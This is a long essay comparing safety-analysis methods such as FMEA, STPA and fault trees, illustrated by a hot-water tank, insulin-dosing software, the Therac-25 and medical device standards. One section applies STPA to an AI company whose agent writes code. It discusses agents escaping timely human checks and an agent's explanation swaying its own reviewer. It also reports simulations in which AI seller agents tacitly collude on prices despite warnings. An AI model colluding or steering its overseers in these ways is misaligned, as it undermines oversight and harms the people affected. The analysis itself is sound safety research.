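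One of their examples comes from Washington state, where a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the device and the ferries had both worked as their designers intended.

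The first premise is true almost by definition, but what counts as an interaction depends on how people divide the system into parts. If a carpet stops a fire door from closing, someone who lists doors and carpets separately will call it an interaction, while someone who lists doorways will call it a defect. Similarly, dividing the Nimrod into zones affected whether a hazard involving its fuel pipes and hot-air ducts counted as an interaction.

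Dividing a system also probably doesn't have to hide its interactions, because a list can include entries for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a heading for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI agents interact. With a heading like this, analysts know to look for such risks, but not which agents to examine. They also couldn't list every interaction. A cooling system with 27 components has 351 pairs and more than 134 million groups of two or more. Nearly all of these groups are harmless, so analysts need a way to pick out the few that matter.

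A weaker claim is more plausible. Any division makes it harder to see interactions between its categories, such as the one between the two AI abilities that were dangerous together while each stayed below its threshold. It may also make interactions within a category easier to see.

### FMEA and STPA on a tank of hot water

Suppose a laundry keeps hot water in an open 1,000-liter tank. A pump fills the tank, a sensor measures the level, and a controller stops the pump when the sensor reports 900 liters. The sensor takes time to smooth out ripples, so its reports are a minute old. The original pump delivered one liter a second, so the tank held 960 liters by the time the pump stopped. The laundry then installs a pump that delivers two liters a second. The water that enters during the delay is now

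flow rate × delay = 2 × 60 = 120 liters,

but there is room for only 100. The tank overflows and scalds someone, although nothing has broken.

The table applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the tank to find component failures, and Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find unsafe commands. The FMEA steps come from *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), and the STPA steps come from Leveson and Thomas.

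| Step | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the parts: pump, sensor, controller | Name the loss (someone is scalded) and the dangerous state that leads to it (the tank overflows) |
| 2 | State what each part is for: the sensor reports the water level | Draw the control structure: the controller starts and stops the pump, and the sensor reports back to the controller |
| 3 | Ask how each part could fail, why, and with what effect: the sensor sticks at 500 liters, so the pump never stops | Ask how each command could be unsafe: the command to stop the pump comes too late |
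| 4 | Score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5, then multiply: 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 | Ask why that could happen: the sensor's report is a minute old |
| 5 | Choose a remedy: test the sensor every month | No separate step, but the answers become requirements: reports must be less than 50 seconds old |

In the third step of STPA, the analyst considers four ways each command could go wrong. It might not come, might come when it shouldn't, might come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might stop too soon or last too long. An engineer who works through these has to consider a late "stop" command. With FMEA, the engineer would probably miss the delay, because the sensor meets its specification and the new pump works perfectly.

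The difference between FMEA and STPA is one of emphasis, though. An FMEA can include a row for the connection between sensor and controller and list "late" as a failure mode. An engineer using STPA who didn't know about the smoothing might attribute a late command to a slow controller and miss the real cause.

STPA also divides the system, first into control loops and then into commands. Suppose the laundry goes back to the original pump but adds a second controller, which pours in up to 80 liters of cold water when the tank gets too hot. Filling alone takes the tank to 960 liters, and cold water alone would take a tank at 900 liters to 980. If both happen at once, the tank reaches 1,040 liters and overflows. Someone checking the cold-water command might well ask whether the pump could be running at the same time. But STPA's basic steps examine one command at a time, so the analyst has to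 think of the combination unprompted.

A control diagram is still a reasonable place to start when a system has more possible interactions than an analyst can examine. Its arrows mark the interactions that designers rely on to keep the system safe.

### Comparisons of the two methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods did and many more. Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA ran the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Sulaman's team did its own comparison on a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

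Sulaman had already analyzed this system with STPA for a study published in 2014. Beer, who had not seen the results, later analyzed it with FMEA from the same documents. By their rough estimate, the two analyses took about the same time. Sulaman listed 22 hazards and Beer 21. When the researchers matched the lists, 11 of the STPA hazards corresponded to 13 of the FMEA ones, because some of Sulaman's were broader. That left 11 hazards that appeared only in the STPA, such as unneeded braking after a false collision signal. (The paper's diagram gives 9, apparently because it subtracts 13 from 22.) Another 8, such as a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, appeared only in the analysis that used FMEA, the older method.

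The researchers also sorted the hazards by type. They report percentages, which convert to the following numbers if each matched group counts as one hazard.

| Type of hazard | Found by either method | STPA | FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| All others | 25 | 17 | 16 |

Switching from STPA to FMEA loses two of the five interaction hazards and only one of the other 25, which is close to the pattern of systematic neglect. But the result also counts against the claim that no list of parts can contain emergent risks, since Beer found three interaction hazards from such a list. Five of the 21 rows in his FMEA covered interfaces between components, so the list had places to record these hazards.

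Two hazards are too few to support a firm conclusion. If Sulaman had been no better at interactions than at everything else, he would still have found all five about one time in seven. Each method also had only one analyst, so we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person. Sulaman then did the matching and sorting himself, although his coauthors reviewed it. Sulaman and colleagues call the two methods' results similar, which seems fair.

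Neither analyst listed any human errors. The researchers suggest this may be because the system involves too little human input. But the system gives the driver a chance to respond before it brakes, and a driver who trusts it too much may stop watching the road. The three controllers in the STPA were all electronic. If Sulaman had treated the driver as a fourth controller, the usual questions about late or missing commands would have covered the driver too.

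*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) used more analysts, with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group analyzed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance, using STPA on one system, FMEA on another and fault trees on the third. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group wrote.

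| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers added the three counts together without removing duplicates. If so, the column measures how much each group wrote, not its chance of finding a particular requirement. Groups using STPA wrote 36% more requirements than groups using FMEA but took 23% longer, so they were only about 10% faster per requirement. Leveson and Thomas say STPA takes much less time than older methods, but that was not true for these beginners. The experiment is decent evidence that STPA prompts people to write more requirements, but it doesn't test the argument about interactions, because the researchers did not report which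 types of requirement each method missed.

Two more recent studies disagree about how much STPA adds. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) tests it on a backup cooling system for spent fuel at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. The plant's FMEA listed 40 ways for the system's 27 components to fail, and a separate analysis listed four operator errors. Koivisto reports that STPA could identify all 40 failures and led to more detailed scenarios similar to the four errors. In one scenario, air in a pipe wrecks the pump during a severe accident, when nobody can reach the valve that would release it.

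He nevertheless concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the added time. That isn't surprising for a simple, mostly manual system at a plant where analysts have been improving the risk assessment since the 1980s. Saying that STPA "could" identify the 40 failures also doesn't show that someone using it without the FMEA would have found them. The nuclear experts he consulted thought the control diagram was the most useful part. It brought together information from many documents and made some dangerous interactions immediately visible.

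Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, were more enthusiastic about STPA. They analyzed a system that warns pilots of a stall and can push the aircraft's nose down. They compared STPA with fault trees and with functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways an aircraft's functions could fail. STPA identified 31 unsafe control actions, 9 of which the other two analyses missed. The functional assessment identified 8 failure conditions, 2 of them unique, and the fault trees identified 12 combinations of faults, 3 of them unique.

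These counts overstate the advantage of STPA, partly because they are counts of different things. One failure condition can correspond to several unsafe control actions. Three of the 31 repeat earlier entries in slightly different words. One of the supposedly new dangers, an undisclosed error in measuring the wing's angle to the air, closely resembles an entry that the functional assessment already rated catastrophic.

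### STPA inside an AI company

Most of these comparisons involved machines with fairly clear boundaries. An AI company is harder to analyze because the people who supervise a model also rely on it for their own work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to an AI agent working inside a company and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss.

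*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with two related methods. It uses public documents to model a typical AI company whose engineers have an AI agent write the company's own code. Its main concern is that people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

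They began with a method for finding gaps in a description of how a system is supposed to work. They applied it to the published safety frameworks and existing laws and found about 50 gaps. The documents named no person or team to carry out four tasks: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. They also named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. Companies may well have assigned these tasks internally, but outsiders can't check, even for the risk assessments, which California law covers.

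For the STPA, the researchers drew three controllers: a safety team, a human engineer and the AI agent. One unsafe control action was ordering the agent to shut down after it had done harm. The safety team might have spotted the danger but needed approval before acting, or the warning might have been stuck in a queue. This is the same problem as the late "stop" command at the laundry, and tests of the model alone would not reveal it.

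The third method, functional resonance analysis, examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up. It revealed a gradual drift in which exceptions to the access rules accumulate, staff delete alerts that never catch anything, and the number of code changes outgrows the time available to review them. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressures weaken all the safeguards together. If faulty changes have to get past four independent checks that each miss 10% of faults, one in 10,000 gets through. If every check drifts until it misses 30%, 81 in 10,000 get through.

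The STPA did not reveal this drift because it covered the controls as the company had designed them. Leveson and Thomas do recommend using STPA to choose warning signs of increasing risk, so the method can help people watch for drift they are already concerned about.

Another finding is that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may just confirm that the code does what the agent says. A control diagram would normally show the explanation as feedback from the agent to its supervisor. This can mislead, because the explanation also influences the supervisor's decision and so gives the agent some control over the person who is meant to control it.

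Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no operational data, so they can't confirm that any of these dangers occur in practice. They expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and describe the results as candidates, not a complete list.

A more serious problem is that the analysis overlooks whatever lies outside the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the company, which excluded rivals, investors and governments. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include what the designers have some control over, which makes sense because a nuclear engineer can't control the wind. But a rival's product launch could shorten every review in the company, and if the rival weren't in the diagram, no one would think to ask about it. On a smaller scale, a diagram of the hospital's admission form that left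 out the pharmacy database would not have helped analysts protect the patient with the allergy.

A control diagram shares this weakness with a list, but it makes some gaps easier to see. A control loop needs a controller, a command and feedback, so it looks unfinished if one of them is missing, whereas a list with a missing entry still looks complete. This helped the researchers spot four tasks with nobody in charge. However, it only works for loops that somebody has started to draw.

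### Groups of AI agents

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) distinguishes risks that emerge when one AI agent uses tools and memory from risks that emerge between agents. The STPA diagram by Carlucci and colleagues has a single box for the agent, so it can represent only the risks from one agent and its surroundings. It therefore misses the risk described in *Institutional AI* (2026), that a group of agents can be dangerous even if each agent is safe.

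*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations covering 15 risks. The researchers kept each agent's role and instructions fixed and changed only the conditions under which the agents interacted, such as who could talk to whom. Agents selling goods sometimes began keeping prices high without being told to cooperate, and warnings not to collude often failed to prevent this. In group discussions, the majority could override a better-informed minority, even when the moderator had initially disagreed with the majority.

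These experiments support the premise that emergent risks arise from interactions between agents, and suggest that testing agents one at a time would miss some of them. Discovering such a risk may require studying the whole group, but once it is known, people can add it to a list and check for it. The researchers' own results are a list of 15, and anyone can now copy "majority sway" or "tacit collusion" onto a worksheet. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise gives multi-agent risks their own category, and cites earlier work by Hammond and colleagues that identified seven risk factors.

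The risk from the colluding sellers would be hard to identify with STPA. Each agent controls only its own price, and no single price is unsafe. An analyst would see the danger only in a diagram that included all the sellers and a regulator who can see their prices and act on them. A company that analyzed its own agent would have no reason to draw that diagram, and might not know which agents its competitors use.

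One way to fill this gap is to combine diagrams with scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) introduces one type of diagram for the agents in a system and another for the steps by which a problem develops, and applies them to electricity grids and social welfare. This may work well for a few dozen agents, but one expert in the survey worried about losing track of "millions of autonomous AI agents running around". An analyst couldn't draw each of them separately and would have to sort them into groups. This further division could hide interactions between agents in the same group.

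### Slow changes in society

Gradual social change is harder still, because there may be no controller to draw. Consider the junior doctors who rely on AI and never learn to diagnose patients themselves. With invented figures, suppose 90% of doctors can now diagnose without AI, the share falls by 3 percentage points a year, and hospitals need at least 50% to have enough teachers. Medical schools decide to act if the share drops to 60%, but new training takes ten years to have any effect. By then the share has fallen by another

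3 × 10 = 30 points,

to 30%. This is the same calculation as for the hot-water tank, with years in place of seconds. To stay above 50%, the schools would have to act at 80%, when there would still be plenty of teachers.

An analyst who drew this as a control loop would have to identify who measures doctors' unaided skill and who can order a change in training. Medical schools, hospitals, regulators and AI companies each control part of the loop, but possibly none of them measures the skill, in which case the diagram would be useful for showing that gap.

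But the analyst would draw the loop only after deciding that the slow loss of skill was worth preventing. STPA begins with a list of losses, which can be incomplete. Carlucci and colleagues used six losses, all from the company's point of view, and deliberately left losses to society for a separate analysis. An AI company could follow every step of STPA correctly and never consider the junior doctors, because their lost skill is not a loss to the company.

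## Medical device standards, which combine the schemes

If every scheme leaves something out, an obvious remedy is to use several, as medical device manufacturers already do. The standards for these devices are formally voluntary, but regulators in the United States and Europe expect a company to follow them or show that its own methods are as good. A company that sells dosing software therefore has to consider hazards, stages and users, and then connect the findings.

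### Four documents for one device

| Document | Main scheme | What the manufacturer has to work out | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, on risk management | Hazard, with scenarios | What could hurt someone, and through what events | 2019 |
| IEC 62304, on software | Stage | What to do at each point in the software's life | 2006, amended in 2015 |
| IEC 62366-1, on usability | Stakeholder, with scenarios | How people will use the device, and what mistakes they could make | 2015, amended in 2020 |
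| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Stage | How to keep the device safe as its data and software change | Draft, January 2025 |

The clauses of IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2006), follow software from planning through design and testing to release and maintenance. Separate clauses cover work that continues throughout, such as managing risks and resolving reported problems. The standard does not cover validation and final release of the device, even if the device consists entirely of software. A company that used only this standard would therefore lack requirements for one of the most important stages.

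Under IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, writes scenarios in which a mistake could cause harm, and watches typical users work through the most serious scenarios.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the draft's 67 pages cover the user interface, risks and data throughout a product's life. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026, and FDA had put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority guidance. FDA finished a narrower document in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can now describe future changes to its AI software in a *predetermined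 change control plan*. Once FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It builds on a 2023 report from the American standards body AAMI and adds no new process or requirements, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). The guide does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so the builder of the admission form that lost a patient's allergy would have to apply ISO 14971 without it.

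The software standard, IEC 62304, is changing more slowly, and Johner Institute thinks its second edition may not appear until 2029. An earlier draft, since withdrawn, added headings for usability and security but let manufacturers use a risk process other than ISO 14971 if they could justify it. The draft would have given manufacturers more schemes while loosening the requirement that connects those schemes.

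### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 makes that connection with a chain:

hazard → sequence of events → hazardous situation → harm

For each hazard, the manufacturer has to consider "reasonably foreseeable sequences or combinations of events" that could create a hazardous situation. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* quotes this requirement and uses it to explain the role of software. Software can't injure anyone by itself, so it isn't strictly a hazard, but it can contribute to a sequence of events that ends in harm.

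A hazardous situation doesn't always lead to harm. A patient who gets too much insulin may eat a sandwich in time. As Outsourced Pharma (2021) explains, an annex to ISO 14971 therefore divides the probability of harm into two parts:

*P* = *P₁* × *P₂*,

where *P₁* is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and *P₂* is the probability that it then leads to harm.

Some practitioners think the formula is useful only for teaching. In *Probability of Occurrence*, a forum discussion between Bills and O'Leary (2023), O'Leary says there are "no circumstances" in which a manufacturer should use it, and notes that the annex sets no requirements. But the chain itself is a requirement, and a simple numerical example shows why it matters.

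### An insulin dose that is too high

Suppose a hospital uses AI software that recommends insulin doses based on a glucose sensor under the patient's skin. The model has in effect learned to recommend one unit for every 40 mg/dL the reading is above 120. Each unit lowers the patient's glucose by about 40 mg/dL.

A year after release, the manufacturer switches to a cheaper sensor supplier. The new sensors pass their tests, but they read 25% too high in patients taking a common painkiller. When one of these patients has a glucose level of 320, the sensor reads 400. The software recommends

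(400 − 120) ÷ 40 = 7 units

instead of 5, and the patient's glucose falls to 40, which is dangerously low, instead of 120.

The software also sounds an alarm when glucose falls faster than the model predicts. With the new sensors, this happens several times a shift. Most of the patients are not harmed. Someone who starts at 160, for example, gets two units instead of one and ends up at 80, which is normal. The nurses get used to silencing the alarm, and one night they silence it for the patient who started at 320.

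| Link | Document most likely to raise it | Why people might still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor supplier changes | IEC 62304, which covers maintenance and the risks of software changes | The software has not changed |
| The model's inputs shift | FDA's draft guidance, under which manufacturers monitor performance after release | The average across all patients may look normal |
| Nurses silence the alarm | IEC 62366-1, under which manufacturers study how people use the device | Users in a short test hear the alarm once, not several times a shift |
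| Together, these leave a patient with too much insulin and no help | ISO 14971, under which manufacturers consider combinations of events | Someone has to know about all three |

A change control plan probably wouldn't help with the first link, because it covers updates the manufacturer makes to its software, and nobody thought of the new sensor as a software update. Monitoring is a better safeguard. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes FDA as expecting developers to watch for problems such as drift, but somebody would still have to sort the results by medication to see this problem.

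The usability standard separates mistakes in normal use from deliberate misuse that a manufacturer can't reasonably design against. Although the nurses silence the alarm on purpose, it would be wrong to call this misuse, because the manufacturer could make the alarm less annoying by fixing the doses that set it off.

The next table shows why someone needs to join the links. The figures are for a single dose.

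| | Before the new sensors | After |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is dangerously high | 0.01% | 1% |
| A nurse silences the alarm without checking the patient | 2% | 50% |
| *P₁*: both happen | 0.0002% | 0.5% |
| *P₂*: the patient then comes to harm | 20% | 20% |
| *P*: probability of harm | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The risk has grown 2,500-fold. A software team that knew about the wrong doses but used the old figure for silenced alarms would expect a 100-fold increase, while a usability team that knew about the silenced alarms but used the old figure for wrong doses would expect a 25-fold increase. Both estimates would be far too low, because the new sensors cause more wrong doses and make the nurses less likely to catch them.

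Teams can also make mistakes when they combine their results. Johner Institute points out that a software bug, the wrong display it produces and the wrong medication that follows all fit ISO 14971's definition of a hazard. Teams can likewise differ on where the hazardous situation begins. The software team might say it begins with the overdose, which makes *P₁* 1% and *P₂* 50% × 20%, or 10%. The usability team might say it begins when a nurse silences the alarm, which makes *P₁* 0.5% and *P₂* 20%. Both teams correctly calculate a 0.1% probability of harm. But if someone combines the usability team's *P₁* with the software team's *P₂*, the result is 0.05%, because it counts the 50% chance of a silenced alarm twice. *ISO 14971 Basic Concepts*, a consultant's guide, says that different teams often carry out complementary analyses in isolation, and that the relationships between hazards and harms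 then tend to be wrong or missing.

### What the Therac-25 fault tree left out

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

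The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong, which has to pass through equipment on a rotating turntable before it reaches the patient. If the strong beam comes on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient gets a huge dose. AECL's previous machine, the Therac-20, had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software.

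AECL analyzed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and wrote that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis". They also assumed that software doesn't wear out and that computer errors are caused by faulty hardware or random interference. AECL still included computer failures in the tree, assigning a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode, but justified neither figure.

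In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected it and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The patient should have received 180 rads but received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and incorrectly indicated that he had received too little radiation. The operator was used to frequent harmless malfunctions, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

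This risk was emergent. The Therac-20 had the same software flaw, but its separate hardware stopped the beam, so the flaw only blew fuses. The danger arose when the old software ran on a new machine without that hardware, used by an operator who had become fast at typing.

Today's standards would give a manufacturer several chances to notice it. A manufacturer following IEC 62304 would have to analyze how software could contribute to a hazardous situation, and one following IEC 62366-1 would watch operators correct their typing and respond to cryptic messages. IEC 62304 also has manufacturers assume that software will fail, with a probability of 1 rather than 10⁻¹¹, when they decide how strictly to develop it. The Johner Institute warns that many people overlook that this assumption applies only to that decision.

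But the fault tree's layout allowed AECL to consider software errors. It had boxes for the computer, which the analysts deliberately filled in with hardware failures only. Another scheme would have helped only if its users had not made the same assumption.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes how AECL combined methods after the accidents. The company used FMEA to identify the most dangerous software functions, then hired a consultant to inspect their code. The consultant found no errors in the code that controlled scanning and energy selection, but couldn't be confident that it was reliable. AECL therefore protected both functions with hardware safeguards that didn't depend on the computer. The numbers in this second analysis were still crude, since AECL assumed one failure per 10,000 hours for every type of software event. The methods were useful together because AECL used the results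 of one to decide where to apply the next.

### Reports that the manufacturer dismissed

AECL's second failure was separate from the fault tree. Hospitals told the company repeatedly that something was wrong.

| When and where | What the hospital reported | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Georgia | A physicist asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam | Said this was not possible |
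| July 1985, Ontario | A patient had an apparent radiation injury | Could not reproduce the fault, suspected a switch and modified it |
| January 1986, Washington | A patient might have received an overdose | Said an overdose was impossible and that there were apparently no similar cases |
| March 1986, Texas | A patient felt burning and an electric shock | Said it knew of no overdoses and suggested an electrical fault |

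The Texas hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, the machine gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist then worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until the physicist explained that they had to type quickly.

Better analysis in 1983 might have prevented all six overdoses. Acting on the reports would have been too late for the first patient but might have saved others. After the Ontario accident, the clinic's consultant recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL didn't install one at the time.

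The two failures also reinforced each other. AECL had told hospitals that its new switch design improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", even though it told the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. The hospital in Washington state had received this claim, and its physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. An overly optimistic hazard analysis can therefore both miss a risk and give people a reason to disbelieve evidence of it.

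IEC 62304 now requires manufacturers to investigate reported problems, tell the people affected and look for trends. These requirements would help a company that was merely disorganized. They might have helped AECL less, because it already had a Hazards Committee and told the Washington hospital that it had referred the matter there.

In February 1987, AECL announced a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high. Leveson and Turner note that it would protect against a wide range of hardware and software faults. This differs from adding headings because the circuit works even if nobody anticipated the fault that triggers it.

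### When two schemes miss the same risk

Suppose a team misses 40% of risks when it works through a list of hazards, and also 40% when it works through the stages of the software's life. The chance that it misses a risk both times is

P(both miss) = P(hazard list misses) × P(stages miss, if the hazard list missed).

If two schemes each miss 40% of risks and their misses are independent, using both reduces the share missed to 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

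The misses won't be independent if one team fills in both lists and there are things it doesn't know. Imagine that a quarter of the risks depend on facts that nobody on the team knows, such as the effect of the painkiller on the new sensors. The team misses all of those under any scheme. It misses each of the others with a probability of 0.2, independently each time. Its miss rate for one scheme is still 40%, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, but the chance that both schemes miss a risk is now

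0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.28.

| Schemes used | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if the team can't see a quarter of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 25% |

The third and fourth schemes add almost nothing for this team. It would do much better to ask a pharmacist.

Combining schemes can also work better than it would if their misses were independent. If the hazard list and the stages each miss 40% of risks but never the same ones, a team that uses both schemes will miss none. If schemes do neglect some risks systematically, one would hope for this result, because each scheme would be good at finding what another tends to miss. The combined miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on how much the misses overlap.

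### How far two lists overlap

The best way to find out which risks a scheme misses is to have people analyze the same device or process twice, using a different scheme each time, and compare the risks they list. Researchers have done this more for hospital care than for devices.

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues studied a London service that treats patients with the blood thinner warfarin. One group of five staff used a healthcare version of FMEA. Another five, with the same mix of jobs, used SWIFT, which prompts people with "what if" questions. The FMEA group listed 72 risks in six hours, and the SWIFT group listed 61 in two hours. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 fully matched something on the FMEA list, 11 partly matched and 33 had no match. The FMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating, and none of them had a full match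 on the SWIFT list.

Two teams can differ this much even when they use the same method, so the difference doesn't show that the two methods find different risks. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) describes a study in which two hospital teams separately applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics. Each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' total risk scores were 1,165 and 4,518, and they disagreed completely about the five most serious failures.

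| Study | What differed | Risks listed | Share of each list that the other team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Team | About 50 and 50 | 34% and 34% |
| Warfarin | Team and method | 61 and 72 | 37% and 32%, with partial matches counted as half |

The overlap was about the same in the warfarin study, where both the team and the method differed. If the method had a large effect, the overlap should have been smaller there. This is only weak evidence that the method matters little, because the studies covered different types of care and different researchers judged the matches. Potts and colleagues also gave both groups the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service, which would have made their lists more alike. Still, anyone who compares two methods using different teams should assume that much of the difference comes from the people.

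Small overlaps suggest that many risks are on neither list. Potts and colleagues estimated the total with a method that biologists use to count animals. The FMEA group found about 37% of the SWIFT group's risks. If it found the same share of all the other risks, its 72 risks were about 37% of the total, so the total was roughly 190. The two groups together found about 110, so both would have missed about 80.

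The true total is probably above 190, because this estimate assumes that the groups' misses were independent, and there are signs that they weren't. Earlier work at the service had identified communication with family doctors as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene, needle injuries, or mismatches between a patient's electronic and paper records. Potts and colleagues blame some of these gaps on the diagram, which covered only what the service directly controlled and left out aspects of care that aren't steps in a process.

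The structure also led the FMEA group in this study to record only part of a risk that someone had already thought of. Somebody in the group raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The group "parked" the general problem because it didn't fit the structure, and listed only a narrower version, the failure to ensure that the patient understands a new dose.

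In the antibiotic study, too, both teams missed some of the same failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two teams' lists with 22 incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. Both teams had a step for giving patients the drug, yet neither wrote down that someone might forget to give it. A consultant who reviewed the lists also noticed that they left out checking for allergies. Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, but the teams' failure to list missed doses is hard to explain by chance or lack of knowledge, since anyone who works on a ward knows that they happen.

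There is less evidence about medical devices. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found 62 hazard analyses of radiotherapy, 12 of which used two methods. One team analyzed the same treatment with both FMEA and STPA. It listed 132 failures using FMEA, and 83 unsafe commands and 472 possible causes of them using STPA. Another study applied FMEA at three sites, which listed 135, 104 and 146 failures. These counts don't show how many risks the lists had in common, even for the three sites that used the same method.

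### One team or several

In the final draft of its machine learning guide, ISO (2026) recommends a risk management team that includes people who understand machine learning, computer systems, software testing, usability and clinical work. This is good advice because such a team can connect the events in a causal chain. For example, an engineer who reports that the model's inputs have shifted may learn from a nurse that the alarm has been going off all week.

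However, members of a single team hear the same briefing and look at the same diagram, so they may soon settle on the same idea of what could go wrong. A second scheme then adds less than it should. Separate teams are more likely to miss different things, but perhaps nobody will connect their findings.

A manufacturer can get some of both benefits by having people work alone first. For the insulin software, the purchasing staff, the engineers and some nurses could each write their own list, then meet to ask what would happen if items from different lists occurred together. They should also check the lists against incident reports, which would have revealed the missed doses in the antibiotic study. They should keep the original lists after the meeting, because teams in Porter and Votta's inspections lost more faults that a member had already found than they gained new ones by meeting.

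## Structure, scope, incentives or skill: what explains a missed risk

Safety documents can omit risks for reasons unrelated to how they are organized. An inspection team, for example, can drop a fault that one of its members had already found. The authors may also have excluded a risk on purpose, avoided a promise that would be expensive to keep, lacked the skill or time to find the risk, or never heard from the colleague who found it. Each of these explanations leads to different predictions from the structural one.

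| Explanation | Effect of changing only the headings | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The same team misses different types of risk | The missed risks fall outside or between the old headings |
| Scope | None | The authors excluded the risk openly, and may cover it elsewhere |
| Incentives | None | The wording is vaguest where a firm promise would cost most |
| Skill and time | None | Better or less hurried analysts find more of every type |
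| Information | None, unless the headings determine who hears a warning | Somebody noticed the risk before it did harm |

### Scope

A company that tracks fifty dangers may watch none of them closely. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high bar for severe harm, saying the bar is meant to ensure that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude".

If scope explains the omissions, a company that changes its scope but keeps its scheme should cover different risks. Comparing two OpenAI frameworks comes close to testing this. OpenAI organized both its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework by hazard, but wrote the second to satisfy California and EU law, with a much lower bar for harm. The second has headings for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the first, and for loss of control, which has no heading of its own in the first.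 OpenAI added these headings because lawmakers wanted more risks covered.

Scope can't explain why people miss risks they meant to cover, or why two companies with similar scopes cover risks so differently.

### Incentives

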